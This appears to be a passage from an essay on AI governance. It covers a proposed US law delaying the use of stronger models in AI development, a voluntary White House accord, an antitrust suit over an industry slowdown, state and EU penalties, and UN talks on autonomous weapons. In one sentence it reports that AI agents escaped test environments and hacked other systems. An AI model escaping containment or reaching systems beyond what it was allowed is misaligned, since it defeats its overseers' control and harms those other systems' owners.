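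Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on choices made by developers and societies. The law he proposed in November includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait internally.

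A rough calculation suggests why a company might accept a 14-day delay in using a new model even if its rivals don't, but want a law requiring everyone to wait before it accepts a 90-day delay. The time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every 3.6 months. If the delay set back all of the company's progress by the same amount, a 14-day wait would leave its models with time horizons about 8% shorter than those of a rival that didn't wait. A 90-day wait would leave them about 43% shorter. These are upper estimates for a single delay, since staff and older models would keep working in the meantime. However, the company would have to wait again with each new generation.

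If enacted, the plan would change what is profitable, because a company that broke the rules could lose the right to train its next model. It is still only a proposal, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that an established company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because outside testing costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one. But any rule that stops reckless firms from winning will help some of their competitors, so a benefit to Anthropic doesn't by itself count against the plan.

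The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies are due to hire auditors before those standards are settled. The accord mostly calls for restraint, but it could indirectly change what is profitable if customers, insurers or government buyers began to turn away companies with bad audits.

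### Courts, regulators and treaties

Antitrust law can discourage companies from showing restraint by exposing them to lawsuits. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

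The suit does change companies' incentives, but it discourages them from slowing down together. It also shows that firms struggle to coordinate partly because of law, which a government can change. There is good reason for caution, since companies allowed to agree to delay a product for safety could use the same meetings to keep prices high. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

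Some American states have passed laws instead of relying on voluntary requests. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, as passed in 2025, applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The published information may matter more than the fine, because customers and courts can use it.

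The European Union has much larger penalties. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At least on paper, these powers change what is profitable.

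How much penalties change the terms of competition depends on how likely they are. Suppose a shortcut would add profit worth 2% of a company's turnover, and the company sees a 50% chance of the maximum fine, 3% of turnover. The expected fine is 1.5% of turnover, so the shortcut still pays. If the shortcut also brings a 10% chance of losing a year's European profits, worth 10% of turnover, the expected loss rises to 2.5% and the shortcut no longer pays. The power to bar companies from the European market may therefore deter some that could afford the fine.

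The first test of the law may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, companies can be penalized for the products they sell but not for some of the most dangerous things they do before selling them.

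No regulator has similar power over armies. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. So far, the decision does not ask governments for restraint. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

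A binding treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's order may look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Inspecting the software may not be enough either. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote harmless-looking code for a device meant to confirm whether an object was a real nuclear weapon. The winning program could make the device accept an object with very little nuclear material in it. A country could have used that trick to get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping its real ones.
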